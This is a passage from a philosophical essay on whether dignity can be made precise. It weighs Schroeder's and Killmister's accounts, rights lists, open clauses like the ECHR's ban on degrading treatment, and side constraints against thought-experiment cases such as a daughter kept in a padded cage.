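Macklin assumed that anyone who makes dignity precise will end up with something else, such as autonomy, but several philosophers have tried to make it precise without replacing it. In 2008 Doris Schroeder separated four concepts of dignity: the inviolable worth that Kant described, the dignity of rank, the dignity of composed behaviour, and the dignity people earn by living virtuously. The distinction helps with assisted suicide, because a patient can lose her composure while her worth remains intact. It doesn't settle whether the doctor may help her, since Velleman and Klampfer were both concerned with a person's worth and still disagreed. Schroeder's scheme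 removes the ambiguity without losing any protection, but it doesn't resolve the borderline cases.

In *Dignity* (2010), Suzy Killmister looked for what Schroeder's four concepts of dignity have in common. She defines dignity as upholding one's own principles, which is about as exact as consent but protects something different. Suppose a charity's donors will pay for a hungry man's dinner only if he kneels and begs while they watch. Nobody else will feed him, and he would rather eat than keep his pride. He is competent and informed, nobody is threatening him, and the dinner does him more good than the kneeling does harm. If the donors' offer leaves his consent valid, the joint principle permits the arrangement. On Killmister's account, the arrangement violates his dignity if he has always refused to beg, but it wouldn't violate the dignity of a street performer who kneels for coins every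 day and doesn't mind.

This account restores that protection and also leaves willing performers alone. But Adams's animal lives by its principles when it recommends itself to the diners, and Steve, eating from a bowl on the floor, may have no principles for his family to violate. The account therefore gives the least protection to beings whose values someone else designed and to people too impaired to have values.

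A list of rights serves Steve better, because he can have a right not to be tortured, sold or experimented on whatever his capacities. Den Hartogh thinks such rights don't need dignity as their basis. Torture is evil partly because it humiliates people and partly because it hurts, and a cat can suffer from it too. The people who draw up a list can also follow Maritain's advice and agree on each right without agreeing on the reason for it. But as Hart pointed out, drafters can't foresee every case, and nobody drafting a list in 1948 was thinking about a person bred to want to be eaten.

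Drafters can cover what precise principles miss by adding an open clause, such as the ban on "degrading treatment" in the European Convention on Human Rights. To limit the danger den Hartogh describes, they could allow only the person concerned, or someone acting on her behalf, to invoke it. A performer could then use the clause against an employer, but a mayor could not use it against the performer. With this limit, however, the clause would not stop the stranger from eating the dying man, who has no wish to complain.

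Constraints can cover that case. Earlier sections set out several: nobody may kill a person except for that person's own sake, nobody may deceive a competent adult out of a decision about his own body, and nobody may make a person for use. None of them contains the word "dignity" or follows from welfare or consent. Together they protect the man in the cottage, the dying man, the patient with high blood pressure and the animal at the restaurant by forbidding specific acts. They have drawbacks, as in the case of the dying patient who wanted to give her organs. It can also be unclear whether a constraint applies, for example when a doctor who helps a patient die is glad of the fee, but a court can deal with that much as it decides whether a ban on vehicles in the park covers toy cars.

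The padded cage is a harder case. Most people object to a family keeping a contented daughter in one, but it is difficult to state a rule that would protect her. "No cages" is too narrow, because the family could switch to a padded leash. "Nobody may treat her as less than a person" is too close to the idea in dispute. McCrudden discusses what Sunstein calls incompletely theorised agreements, in which people reach the same result without sharing a theory that justifies it. Here, people agree on the result but don't yet have even a rule. An open word such as "dignity" or "degrading" lets them protect the daughter now and look for the rule later. They should keep looking, because a strong conviction that nobody can explain may be wrong, as most people now think Kass's conviction about in vitro fertilisation was.
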